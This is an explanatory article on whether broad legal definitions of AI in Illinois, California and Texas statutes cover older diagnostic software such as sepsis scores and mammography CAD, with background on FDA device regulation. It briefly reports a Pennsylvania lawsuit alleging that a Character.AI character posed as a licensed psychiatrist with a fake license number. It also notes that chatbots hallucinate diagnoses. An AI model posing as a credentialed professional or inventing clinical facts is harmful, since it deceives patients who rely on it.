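# How Broad Legal Definitions of AI Reach Older Diagnostic Software

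## What is legacy diagnostic software, and how does it differ from a chatbot?

Legacy diagnostic software uses fixed rules, statistical models or machine learning to screen for, detect or score disease. Machine learning means setting a program's internal numbers from example data rather than by hand. Unlike a chatbot, legacy diagnostic software does not hold conversations or generate content. Hospitals and clinics have used it for decades, for example to mark suspicious areas on mammograms or to warn staff that a patient may be getting dangerously ill.

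Since 2024 many legislatures have passed laws on artificial intelligence (AI) in health care. Many of these laws were prompted by chatbots, which run on generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images, audio or video. But some of the laws define AI much more broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A mammography program from 1998 takes in an image and outputs a prediction. Whether a law written with chatbots in mind also binds a clinic using that program depends partly on how the program works.

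### Six example tools

Six tools span the range from a sheet of paper to a chatbot.

- The PHQ-9 is a paper questionnaire for depression. A patient rates nine symptoms over the past two weeks from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and someone adds up the answers. Totals run from 0 to 27, and clinicians commonly treat 10 or more as a reason to look further. On paper the PHQ-9 is not software. Once a tablet does the adding, it is.
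- A fixed-rule alarm in an electronic patient record compares measurements with limits that people chose. One widely used rule for possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, alerts staff when a patient meets two of four conditions: abnormal temperature, a heart rate above 90 beats a minute, more than 20 breaths a minute, or an abnormal white blood cell count.
- A sepsis risk score built with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, combines similar measurements into one probability.
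- A mammography program of the 1990s is an example of computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a medical image for a clinician to check.
- A neural network, a model made of layers of simple connected calculations, examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Some products of this type issue a result before any clinician has interpreted the image, which makes them autonomous diagnostic devices.
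- A chatbot built on a large language model answers questions in free text. Developers train the model on a very large body of writing to predict which word comes next, and the chatbot assembles its reply from those predictions.

Anyone with a pencil can reproduce the first two results. The risk score and the CAD program need more explanation.

### From measurements to a risk score

The measurements that go into a logistic regression are called features. Each feature has a weight, a number that sets how much it raises or lowers the result. To find the weights, statisticians collect records of past patients with known outcomes, and an algorithm searches for the weights that make those outcomes most probable. Scoring a new patient then takes a few multiplications and additions.

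Here is a toy version with three features and invented weights. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen.

z = −9 + (0.04 × heart rate) + (0.10 × breaths per minute) + (0.8 × lactate)

For a patient with a heart rate of 110, 24 breaths a minute and a lactate level of 3.0, the three products are 4.4, 2.4 and 2.4. Adding them to the intercept of −9 gives a z of 0.2. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), converts any value of z into a number between 0 and 1, and here it gives a probability of 0.55. A patient with values of 100, 20 and 2.5 has a z of −1.0 and a probability of 0.27, and one with values of 80, 16 and 1.0 has a probability of 0.03. The weights can also be interpreted directly, since each extra unit of lactate multiplies the predicted odds of sepsis by e^0.8, or about 2.2.

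A probability does not summon a nurse, so the hospital also needs a threshold above which the software raises an alarm. At 0.50 only the first of the three patients triggers one. At 0.20 the second does as well. Suppose that the hospital scores 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have sepsis. The results might look like this:

| Threshold | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
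|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25 | 25 | 19 | 50% | 98% |
| 0.20 | 37 | 13 | 47 | 74% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 46 | 4 | 128 | 92% | 87% |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that the software flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it does not flag. The model and the patients are the same in every row. Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.05 finds 21 more cases but produces 109 more false alarms, and no setting eliminates both kinds of error. Choosing a threshold is a judgement about medicine and staffing, because a missed case can kill, but repeated false alarms make staff slower to answer real ones.

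### From a mammogram to a mark

The CAD programs of the 1990s applied the same weighing and cutoff steps to small regions of an image. Mammograms were on film, so a scanner first converted each one into a grid of brightness values. The program then ran filters, which compare each point in the grid with its surroundings, to find bright specks that might be calcium deposits and larger patches that might be tumors. Most of the many candidates it found were harmless.

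For each candidate, the program calculated features that engineers had chosen in advance based on what radiologists look for, such as size, contrast, how many specks lay close together, and whether lines radiated from the edge of a patch. A formula or a small neural network combined these features into a score. The program dropped candidates that scored below a threshold and marked the rest with symbols. On the ImageChecker, an early commercial system, a triangle marked calcium specks and an asterisk marked a possible mass. The radiologist first studied the films without the marks, then re-examined the marked places and made the decision.

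The threshold matters even more here because cancer is rare among women who come for screening. Suppose a program leaves one false mark on every two images. A standard examination has four images, so a thousand examinations produce about 2,000 false marks, while only around five of the thousand women have cancer. Nearly every mark is then false, even if the program catches most of the cancers. Researchers later disagreed about whether the marks helped patients.

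Newer neural networks, such as those for retinal photographs, don't use hand-picked features. Engineers supply images that specialists have already graded, and training adjusts a very large number of weights until the network's outputs match the grades. As in older software, the network then produces a score, and a threshold turns it into a result such as "refer to an eye specialist" or "test again in a year".

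### Locked and adaptive software

*Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote for its outside advisers, defines a locked model as one that gives the same output each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. The arithmetic of the PHQ-9 is locked in this sense, and so are the sepsis score, the mammography program and the retinal network as makers normally sell them. Adaptive software, which the FDA calls continual machine learning, keeps learning from new data, so the same input can give one result today and another next month. A sepsis score that recalculated its weights every night from the hospital's latest patients would be adaptive. As of November 2024, the FDA had not authorized any adaptive device.

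Locked software can still change, because its maker can release a new version. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, and later changes generally require a new submission. Since 2022, a statute has let makers avoid some of those submissions by first filing a plan that describes the changes they expect to make and how they will test them.

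Locking doesn't keep a tool accurate, either. If a hospital starts ordering lactate tests for healthier patients, or its population grows older, the sepsis score's weights stay the same but its error rates change. The FDA calls this data drift.

Chatbots don't fit neatly into this scheme. Even when a chatbot's weights are frozen, it usually chooses among likely next words partly at random, so the same question can produce differently worded replies and sometimes different advice. Such a chatbot falls outside the FDA's definition of a locked model. Its maker may also not control the weights. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a device built on another company's model can change when that company updates the model.

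### How the tools fail

The retinal network has only a few possible outputs, so a tester can measure its errors by running it on photographs from patients whose condition specialists have established. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first autonomous device of this kind. In the trial behind it, the software flagged 87% of patients with more than mild disease and cleared 91% of the others. These figures hold only for patients and cameras like those in the trial, but a clinic can repeat the test on its own patients.

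Explaining why the network flagged a particular photograph is much harder than testing the network, though the two are easy to confuse. The FDA describes non-generative models as "generally considered reproducible, even if not fully explainable or transparent." A person can follow a logistic regression with three weights far more easily than a neural network with millions, but a tester can measure the error rates of both in the same way.

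A chatbot has no such short list of outputs. Someone could ask it about the sepsis patient above in any words, and it might summarize the case correctly or add a laboratory value that nobody measured. False content that the software presents as fact is usually called hallucination. The FDA's 2024 briefing gives the example of a product meant only to summarize a patient's visit. If it hallucinates, the summary may contain a diagnosis that the doctor never raised, which is well outside the job its maker described. A chatbot may also begin with general information and, as Arnold & Porter point out, become more directive as the conversation continues.

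In August 2026 the FDA asked for public comment on how to evaluate generative devices. Its nonbinding discussion paper, quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), contrasts them with software that has "bounded inputs and fixed outputs". Evaluators test bounded software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but the range for a generative device may be too large for that to be practical. The agency suggested an alternative modeled on how doctors qualify, with benchmark tests of knowledge and safety followed by a check on real clinical cases.

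The older tools can still cause harm. A false negative from the retinal software can send a patient with damaged eyes home for a year, and a badly chosen threshold can repeat the same mistake across many patients. But repeated mistakes are easier to find and correct, and the rules that suit them may work poorly for a chatbot.

### How old and how large the field is

The best public record of these products in the United States is the FDA's list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Its earliest entry dates from September 1995. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a software vendor's guide, names the first device as PAPNET, which used neural networks to pick out cells on cervical smears for a person to recheck. The first radiology entry is a mammography CAD system from 1998, the year the ImageChecker reached the market.

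Authorizations became frequent much later. In *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, Golshani and Joseph (2026) counted 1,430 up to the end of 2025, averaging 1.8 a year between 1995 and 2014 and 264 a year from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 1,376 came through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, according to *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) found that the list had grown to 1,614 entries by autumn 2026, of which 1,553 were 510(k) clearances. Only 42 of the 1,614 predate 2016.

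These are counts of authorizations, and a new version of an old product can get its own entry. Alshahrani estimates that the 1,614 entries represent 1,195 distinct devices. About three quarters of the entries are in radiology. A quarter are scanners and other imaging systems, which typically use AI for tasks such as reducing image noise.

The list also understates how much legacy diagnostic software is in use. The FDA finds devices mainly by searching their public summaries and classifications for AI-related terms, and it warns that the result is not comprehensive. The search can miss an older program whose summary uses other terms. The list omits software that never needed FDA authorization, including many alarms and scores inside patient records. Golshani and Joseph found no entries under a psychiatry panel, although computer-scored depression questionnaires are common.

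Whether the FDA has authorized any generative AI devices depends on what "generative" means. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorizations and found more than 100 devices that use AI to generate data, but none that use a large language model. Software that generates images could count as generative AI under a literal reading of the definition, though few people would confuse it with a chatbot. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (The Medical Futurist, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorized no language models by September 2026.

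In June 2026 a company called UpDoc complicated this distinction by announcing FDA clearance for software that uses language models to talk with diabetes patients about their insulin. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, found a December 2025 clearance for UpDoc but could not confirm that the announcement referred to it. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for that clearance mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. Patients can report their readings by voice or text, and fixed logic computes the insulin dose from a plan that a clinician has set. Any language model in the product would be an interface to a calculator of the older kind. Most likely, the FDA has cleared a product with a conversational front end but has not cleared any general medical chatbot.

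### Why legislatures acted

Chatbots were still reaching the public through companion apps and general-purpose assistants. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), a survey by a legal and consulting group, attributes the surge in chatbot bills to public concern about harmful or inaccurate answers, missed mental health crises and effects on minors. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the maker of Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. The state alleges that one character presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake Pennsylvania license number, and it argues that the company was practicing medicine without a license.

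The number of state bills on AI and health rose from 15 in 2023 to 168 in 2025, according to Lattof (2026), *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health*, a memo for Colorado's legislature. Manatt Health, which counts differently, found more than 280 bills in 2026. By late July, 33 of them had become law in 22 states, and seven legislatures were still in session. Manatt's detailed tally includes twelve chatbot laws from eleven states. Most require operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and ten require the chatbot to detect signs of self-harm and respond appropriately.

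Another seven of the 2026 laws govern the use of AI in clinical care, mostly in mental health. Colorado and Maine, for example, now let licensed professionals use AI in therapy only for administrative or supplementary support. The effect of laws like these depends largely on how they define AI, because a therapist may have a chatbot and a computer-scored PHQ-9 open on the same screen.

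## Which words in the statutes bring older software in?

Illinois, California and Texas have all enacted closely related definitions of AI based on inference. The Illinois General Assembly adopted its definition in *Public Act 103-0804*, a 2024 amendment to the state's Human Rights Act. California lawmakers adopted theirs in 2024 through AB 2885, and the same wording appears in section 1339.75 of the Health and Safety Code. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, reproduces that wording. The Texas Legislature adopted its definition in 2025 through HB 149, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*.

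| Element | Illinois | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | "a machine-based system" | "an engineered or machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy" | "any machine-based system" |
| Objective | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | the same | "for any explicit or implicit objective" |
| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" | "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs" |
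| Outputs | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | no list | "including content, decisions, predictions, or recommendations" |
| Effect | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | the same | the same |

Software has to meet every element to count as AI. Most of the elements turn out to exclude very little.

Definitions that require a machine exclude the paper PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that anyone can score by hand, but not the tablet version. Some definitions cover paper too. The National Conference of State Legislatures' *State Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Related Terms Definition Examples* (2024) includes a Maryland provision in which "algorithmic decision system" covers "decisions on paper". That provision is in the state's finance and procurement code, so it doesn't apply to a private clinic's paper questionnaires.

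Every tool in question has an explicit objective, which is to find or score disease. The meaning of "implicit objective" is less clear. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher, asks what one would be in Custis, Walker and colleagues, a set of commentaries that the policy organization Aspen Digital published in 2026, and finds no good answer. Makers of older software don't need an answer, because an explicit objective is enough.

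A sepsis score is plainly a prediction. The triangle that a 1990s program put on a mammogram is harder to classify, since it is neither a decision nor quite a recommendation. But it doesn't have to match a listed type of output, because the lists in Illinois and Texas only give examples and California has no list. The software also only has to be able to affect an environment, as an alarm does when it brings a nurse to a bedside. Mitchell thinks the definition covers a traditional weather forecast worked out from physics equations, because people put on coats and farmers decide when to plant in response to it.

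California's definition describes an AI system as one that varies in its level of autonomy, but a court is unlikely to read this as excluding software that always works the same way. The maker of a locked mammography program could argue that the program's autonomy never varies. But California's drafters seem to have taken the phrase from a separate sentence in an international definition, which observes that AI systems differ from one another in autonomy, and applied it to each system individually. Read literally, the phrase would also exclude any chatbot that runs with a fixed degree of autonomy.

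Nearly everything therefore depends on the verb "infers".

### How "make" became "infer"

The international definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries whose recommendations are not legally binding. Its 2019 text covered any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" toward objectives people set. The sepsis alarm would probably meet that test, since a program can make a recommendation without working out its own method for doing so.

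According to Garcia and Tursman, whose essays open and close the Aspen handbook, ChatGPT's release in late 2022 set off a push to make sure that existing definitions covered systems like it. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023. The marked-up version, which The Living Library reposted, adds "content" to the list of outputs and replaces "makes" with "infers". The revision widened the definition to take in chatbots, but it may cover less older software than the previous version did.

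Congress had already copied the 2019 text into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, adding that AI systems take in information about their surroundings, automatically build models from it, and use those models to work out possible actions. New York's General Business Law, in the copy at Counsel Stack's *§ 1700. Definitions*, follows the federal text closely and joins the steps with "and", so a system has to perform all of them. An alarm with hand-set limits builds no model, so it should fall outside the definition. One of Utah's statutes in the NCSL collection omits the extra steps and covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions with some effect on an environment. Under that wording, even a PHQ-9 on a tablet might be AI if "10 or more, look further" counts as a recommendation.

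Colorado put the OECD's 2023 wording, lightly edited, into a 2024 consumer protection act, and the Texas definition matches Colorado's word for word. As first introduced, Texas's HB 149 limited AI to machine learning and related technologies "that use data to train statistical models" for tasks that normally take human intelligence or perception. Washington State had enacted almost identical language the year before. A fixed-rule alarm isn't trained on data, so the original bill would clearly have excluded it. A later version, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, uses the inference definition, as does the enacted act. The act also requires courts to construe it broadly.

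### Does a fixed rule infer?

The sepsis alarm checks a patient's measurements against its limits, and hardly anyone would call that inferring in ordinary English. Mitchell likewise writes that rule-based systems can't be said to infer in either the everyday or the technical sense, and gives as an example ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist. She is criticizing the definition, because it then leaves out things that people have long called AI. It would also leave out a hospital's old alarm, which would be good for the hospital.

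The definition's wording and history both support the narrower reading, under which software that follows hand-written rules does not count as AI. The system must infer how to generate its outputs, but when an alarm follows hand-written rules, people have already decided how it does so. If every calculation counted as inference, the OECD's replacement of "makes" with "infers" would have changed nothing, and courts generally try to give each word of a statute some effect. Drafters can also name hand-written rules explicitly when they want to cover them. Canada's government, which Custis and colleagues quote, lists "rules-based systems" and regression among the techniques in its definition of automated decisions. California's AB 2575, as it stood in April 2026, expressly covered decision support that follows "clinical practice guidelines".

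There is also a reasonable case that the definitions cover rule-based software. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who wrote the Colorado commentary for Custis and colleagues, reads that state's definition as covering inferential systems "whether rule-based, statistical, or driven by machine learning". Texas's definition uses the same words. The Council of Europe's *AI Systems*, a guide to the technical terms, counts "knowledge, rules and code" that people supply during development as a kind of input. If the alarm's limits are input, the alarm arguably derives its output from input. Mitchell's weather forecast example also counts against her own position, because she thinks the definition covers the physicists' equations, which are also rules.

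Colorado's 2024 act excluded calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers from its "high-risk" category. This suggests that a calculator could be an AI system under the act, since the exclusion would otherwise have been pointless. The exclusion did not apply if the calculator was a substantial factor in a decision about providing health care. Colorado has since switched to the term "automated decision-making technology".

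Rule-based software also varies. INTERNIST-1, a 1971 program mentioned by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, started from a patient's symptoms and searched for a diagnosis. Such a program can reach a conclusion that nobody wrote down for that patient, which is much closer to inference than comparing a pulse with 90.

The argument against covering the simple alarm is the stronger one, but it isn't a settled rule, and the broad-construction clause weakens it in Texas. The European Union uses nearly the same definition, but guidance in the preamble to its AI Act excludes systems that only execute rules people wrote. None of the three state definitions includes similar guidance.

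### Does a formula with frozen weights infer?

The sepsis risk score got its weights from an algorithm, but since the hospital froze them the software has only multiplied and added.

The maker of an older diagnostic program could argue that the present tense excludes it, because the statutory system "infers" from the input it receives. The deployed program receives one patient's measurements, and the method for turning them into a probability was settled years ago. On this view, the inference happened once, when a statistician developed the method, and the product used on the ward merely applies the result.

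The Council of Europe guide rejects this reading. It treats the phrase "infer how to generate outputs" as also referring to the build phase, when developers derive the model. State courts don't have to follow a European guide, but they have a stronger reason to reach the same result. The retinal network and many chatbots also run on frozen weights, so excluding the regression on this ground would exclude them too, along with most of what the legislatures had in mind. The definitions don't depend on the number of weights, so a model with three is treated the same as one with several billion.

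A legislature can define AI in a way that excludes locked software. An older Texas provision in the NCSL collection limits AI systems to those capable of "learning and adapting behavior" based on their earlier actions. This excludes locked diagnostic software, but also a chatbot that stays the same from one conversation to the next.

If fitted weights bring a formula in, coverage depends on where the weights came from. The sepsis software would give the same probabilities if a committee of doctors had picked the same three weights by judgement, but it would then have the same defense as the fixed alarm. A clinic can't tell from the screen how the weights were chosen. It has to ask the developer, and the developer of a 1990s program may no longer exist.

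Many clinical scores fall between hand-written rules and models fitted to data, because researchers fitted a regression and then rounded the weights into points. The PHQ-9 comes close to this category. Its questions and the way they are added up are fixed, but researchers chose the cutoff of 10 by comparing patients' totals with the results of clinical interviews. Because people rather than a machine made that comparison, a tablet version of the PHQ-9 probably falls outside the statutory definitions, though only narrowly.

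### The narrow definitions

Legislatures that want to cover only chatbots can use narrower definitions. California defines generative AI as AI that can generate "derived synthetic content", such as text, images and audio. Illinois defines it as AI that responds to human prompts and simulates content that people produce. Utah's 2024 definition requires "non-scripted outputs", which may best separate older software from newer, because a retinal program that prints "refer to an eye specialist" selects from a few scripted messages.

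New York's companion law defines an "AI companion" as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship. The system must do all three of these things to simulate it: remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. A PHQ-9 depression questionnaire on a tablet comes close, since it can store last month's answers and asks about hopelessness without being prompted. But the definition doesn't cover it, because it doesn't simulate a relationship or sustain a dialogue.

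California's AB 1979, which became law in September 2026, uses the term "health care chatbot". The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) summarizes the July text, which defines this as a generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses. The definition covers only systems that operators market to consumers as supporting health services, and that support those services using health information consumers share or the system infers about them.

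The table applies five definitions to the six example tools, with the PHQ-9 split into its paper and tablet forms. The entries are interpretations of the text, not rulings.

| Tool | Inference definition (Illinois, California, Texas) | New York's general definition of AI | Generative AI (California) | "AI companion" (New York) | "Health care chatbot" (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 on paper | No | No | No | No | No |
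| PHQ-9 on a tablet | Probably not | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Fixed-rule sepsis alarm | Disputed, probably not | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Logistic regression sepsis score | Probably | Probably | No | No | No |
| 1990s mammography CAD | Probably, if data set its weights | Probably | No | No | No |
| Retinal neural network | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chatbot on a large language model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if designed as a companion | Only if marketed for health |

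The three columns on the right show the same clear answer for every older tool, but combining old and new software can change that answer. If a developer has a language model read the PHQ-9 aloud and respond to the patient's remarks, California's chatbot term may apply even though the score is still a sum of nine numbers. UpDoc's insulin software raises the same question because it combines a conversational interface with fixed dosing logic.

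### Why drafters choose the broad version

Chatbot laws could all use the narrow terms, but many legislators prefer a broad one, partly because they have seen a definition go out of date. The federal definition of 2020 does not mention generating content, and ChatGPT appeared less than two years after Congress passed it. Nathan Walker, who wrote the federal commentary for Custis and colleagues, argues that the definition covers generative AI anyway, though the text does not say so explicitly. He praises it for naming no particular technique, because that lets it cover methods that nobody has invented yet. Naming no technique also lets it cover methods from 1995.

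Drafters also worry that if a law covered only large language models, a company could evade it by offering a scripted bot that gives equally bad advice. Nicholas Garcia, in Garcia and Tursman, describes the task as drawing a line that companies cannot easily evade and that does not cover ordinary software. He sees the constant difficulty of drawing such a line as a sign that "AI" is not a stable category.

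Having one definition everywhere also appeals to lawmakers and businesses. At the launch of an NCSL report on AI, the Kentucky senator Whitney Westerfield recommended "a common vocabulary" to fellow legislators. Oregon's Joint Task Force on Artificial Intelligence produced a set of terms for use in drafting bills and pointed drafters to the OECD and the EU for others, though it also noted that an industry may have its own definitions and gave the FDA as an example. A company that sells in all fifty states would rather check a single definition, and Walker reports that the Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, recommends the OECD's.

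Garcia and Tursman report from interviews with legislative staff that drafters often copy whole definitions from one law to another, even when the laws have very different goals, and can see little of the assumptions built into those definitions. MultiState's *What Is AI?*, an early trade newsletter on state bills, warned that a broad definition could cover tools that companies had used for years before generative AI.

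### How a hiring definition reached therapists

Illinois is an example of a copied definition. In 2024 its legislators were worried about employers using predictive software on job applicants and workers. The resulting bill was nicknamed the "Limit Predictive Analytics Use" bill, according to *AI Regulation Continues to Grow as Illinois Amends Its Human Rights Act*, from the human resources association SHRM. The Senate added the inference definition by amendment that May, according to DataGuidance's *Illinois*, a legal news report. The breadth made sense for this purpose, because an old regression that ranks job applicants can discriminate just as a neural network can. The amendment made certain uses of AI by employers a possible civil rights violation, so the broad definition posed little risk to harmless programs.

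Section 2-101 of the Illinois Human Rights Act defines "artificial intelligence" for the act's article on employment. The terms in that section apply "strictly in the context of this Article", but in 2025 the Illinois General Assembly gave "artificial intelligence" the same meaning in the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which restricts AI in psychotherapy. Whether a screening program counts as AI under the therapy act therefore depends on a definition written for employment law.

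The same definition leads to a question about discrimination in the employment article, but in the therapy act it leads straight to a list of things that a therapist may not let AI do, including to "detect emotions or mental states". Software can violate that item by working exactly as its maker intended. An amendment to the definition with employers in mind could now change what therapists may use. A 2026 bill before the Illinois General Assembly also contains the definition word for word.

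Texas HB 149 applies its definition of AI generally and also adds it, by cross-reference, to the state's existing laws on biometric identifiers and consumer data.

### Which laws actually spill over

The common criticism that chatbot laws define AI too broadly is a fair description of their wording, but a broad definition may have no effect on how a law applies. The laws fall into three groups.

The largest group consists of laws whose own terms limit them to chatbots. New York's companion law opens with the full federal-style definition of AI but covers only AI companions, which excludes mammography programs. Section 1339.75 of California's Health and Safety Code also includes the inference definition, but uses it to define generative AI, and its duty covers only messages about patients' clinical information that generative AI has written. The disclosure duty that Manatt Health found in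 most of the 2026 chatbot laws also makes sense only if there is a conversation.

Other laws are meant to cover clinical software generally. AB 1979 has a separate part on any "clinical decision support system", which includes scores and classifications. Colorado's 2024 act covered systems that influence decisions about health care services, regardless of technique. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in April 2026 that AI in health care is decades old. Its examples of harm include a 2007 tool that estimated whether a woman could safely give birth vaginally after a cesarean and underestimated the chances of Black and Latino patients. Legislators with that tool in mind intend to regulate older software, whether or not they are right to do so.

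Spillover in the strict sense comes from laws that are aimed at chatbots but use the broad term "artificial intelligence" in the operative clause. The Illinois therapy act is the clearest case. Its purpose clause refers to "unregulated artificial intelligence systems", but its prohibitions apply to anything that meets the definition of AI used in hiring law.

A broad definition of AI does not by itself cause trouble for older software, though. The California Legislature's *AB 489* (2025) also borrows its definition from the Government Code, but it targets technology that poses as a licensed professional. The Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta (2025) explained the bill as a way to keep people from confusing "an automated chatbot" with a member of their care team. A program that prints asterisks on a mammogram does not pose as a professional, so the broad definition has almost no effect on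 its users.

HB 149 is the hardest to classify because its broad scope seems deliberate, but its notice duty seems to come from a different kind of law. It is a general AI law, and its sponsors gave up an earlier, narrower definition, which suggests that they accepted the breadth. Its health care provision applies whenever a provider uses an AI system "in relation to health care service or treatment", which easily includes a retinal scan. Yet the provider must tell people that they are "interacting with an artificial intelligence system". That wording suits a chatbot, but few patients would say that they had interacted with the software that read their scan.

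### Should lawmakers define AI at all?

Legal scholars distrusted these definitions before chatbots became common. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, derived six requirements for legal definitions from EU and US legal principles. A definition should cover every case the law's purpose requires, cover no others, and be precise, understandable, easy to apply and flexible enough to survive technical change. Existing definitions of AI, including the OECD's 2019 text, clearly met only the flexibility requirement.

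Whether a definition meets the first requirement depends on the law's purpose, so the same words can be acceptable in one Illinois statute and excessive in another. The requirement that a definition be easy to apply is hard to meet if a clinic has to trace where a formula's weights came from.

Schuett proposes instead that lawmakers leave the term AI out of the scope clause and describe the risk. They would name a technical approach, an application or a capability, and preferably a combination, such as facial recognition for law enforcement that uses supervised learning. Naming a technical approach would do little to exclude older diagnostic software, because Schuett defines supervised learning as learning a function from labeled examples, which covers fitting a sepsis score to past patients with known outcomes. Naming an application or capability would work much better. For example, "holds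 open-ended conversations with consumers about their health" describes health chatbots but none of the older tools, and California's definition of a health care chatbot is already close to this description.

Schuett answers the objection that judges already cope with many vague legal terms by arguing that some terms are vaguer than others and that "AI" is among the vaguest. Leaving the question to judges would not make it easier to answer.

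In *You Might Be a Robot* (2019), Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley argue that there may be no good definition of robots or AI, because the technology changes quickly and the line between smart and dumb machines keeps moving. They give examples of laws that cover the wrong things, including a California law on social media bots whose wording could cover a person with a smartphone. Their main advice is to regulate conduct, for example by prohibiting dangerous driving instead of trying to decide which cars are robots. Where the law has to single out robots, they prefer that courts decide case by case. If there must be a definition, they prefer a temporary one from a regulator.

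AB 489 supports the advice to regulate what software does, because it prohibits posing as a doctor, which older software doesn't do. The Illinois therapy act shows the limits of that advice, because a legislature can choose a verb as carelessly as it chooses a definition. The act's use of "detect," together with its borrowed definition of AI, brings screening tools within its reach.

More recent writers disagree about whether to repair the definition or do without it. Christine Custis, in Custis and colleagues, sees value in breadth, because a definition that covers past and present technology makes it easier to apply existing law to new systems. Mitchell would like drafters to explain "infer" in plain terms and to mention training data, which would more clearly include the regression and exclude the simple alarm. In "When Not to Define AI", the closing essay in Garcia and Tursman, Garcia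 observes that companion terms such as "deployer" or "high-risk system" often matter more than the definition of AI, and that a law about a harm older than AI may not need to mention AI at all. According to MultiState, New York legislators took this approach to deepfakes by adding images "created or altered by digitization" to an existing offense.

The Illinois therapy act prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. Without the phrase about AI, the prohibition would still cover a chatbot practicing as a therapist. The act's borrowed definition of AI matters mainly in the sections on what licensed therapists may do with their own software.

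## How has the FDA decided which medical software to regulate?

Before state legislatures began defining AI, Congress had already adopted a definition of medical devices that covered more software than anyone had planned. Since the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, US law has treated almost any article as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease. The statute lists instruments, machines and implants, then adds any "other similar or related article". Read literally, the definition covers a program that calculates body mass index. The FDA spent the next four decades deciding which software not to regulate, and in 2016 Congress removed some software from the definition.

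### What the maker intends

Intended use is what the maker says a product is for, and the FDA judges it mainly from labels, advertising and similar statements. The method inside the product is not part of the definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance on programs that advise clinicians, mentions software that analyzes images of the retina to let people into a secure building. That software is not a device, but software that analyzes retinal images for damage from diabetes is, even if the two programs share most of their code.

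The FDA also applies the definition to each function of a product separately. If a hospital's patient record system includes an appointment reminder and a sepsis alarm, only the alarm is a device.

### Leaving low-risk software alone

In 1989 the FDA drafted a general policy on which computer products it would regulate. Medical software then multiplied and diversified until the draft no longer dealt with all the issues, and the FDA withdrew it in 2005, according to the agency's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022). The FDA classified particular types of software one at a time instead of writing another overarching policy.

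In 2013, as health apps spread on smartphones, the FDA published guidance that relied heavily on enforcement discretion, which means choosing not to enforce the device rules against a product even though it may legally be a device. The 2022 version extends this treatment to apps that coach patients on diet or exercise, and to simple calculations that medical schools teach and clinicians routinely use. The examples include the Apgar score for newborns, the Glasgow Coma Scale and the NIH Stroke Scale, all of which add up points that a clinician has assigned. The PHQ-9 depression questionnaire is not among the examples, but its arithmetic is no harder.

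The FDA also does not enforce the rules against some software for patients, such as a program that takes a checklist of common symptoms and returns possible conditions and advice on when to consult a professional.

The agency can grant enforcement discretion quickly and withdraw it without a vote in Congress. The software also remains a device that the FDA has not reviewed, so state laws that exempt only FDA-authorized products may not exempt it.

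### What Congress removed

Section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on December 13, 2016, gave makers something firmer. As Shapiro and Newberger (2017), in *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation*, explain, it excludes listed kinds of software from the definition of a device, so the FDA has no device rules to enforce or waive. There are five categories:

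- administrative software for health care facilities
- software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with disease
- electronic patient records, under certain conditions
- software that stores, transfers or displays test results and device data
- some clinical decision support

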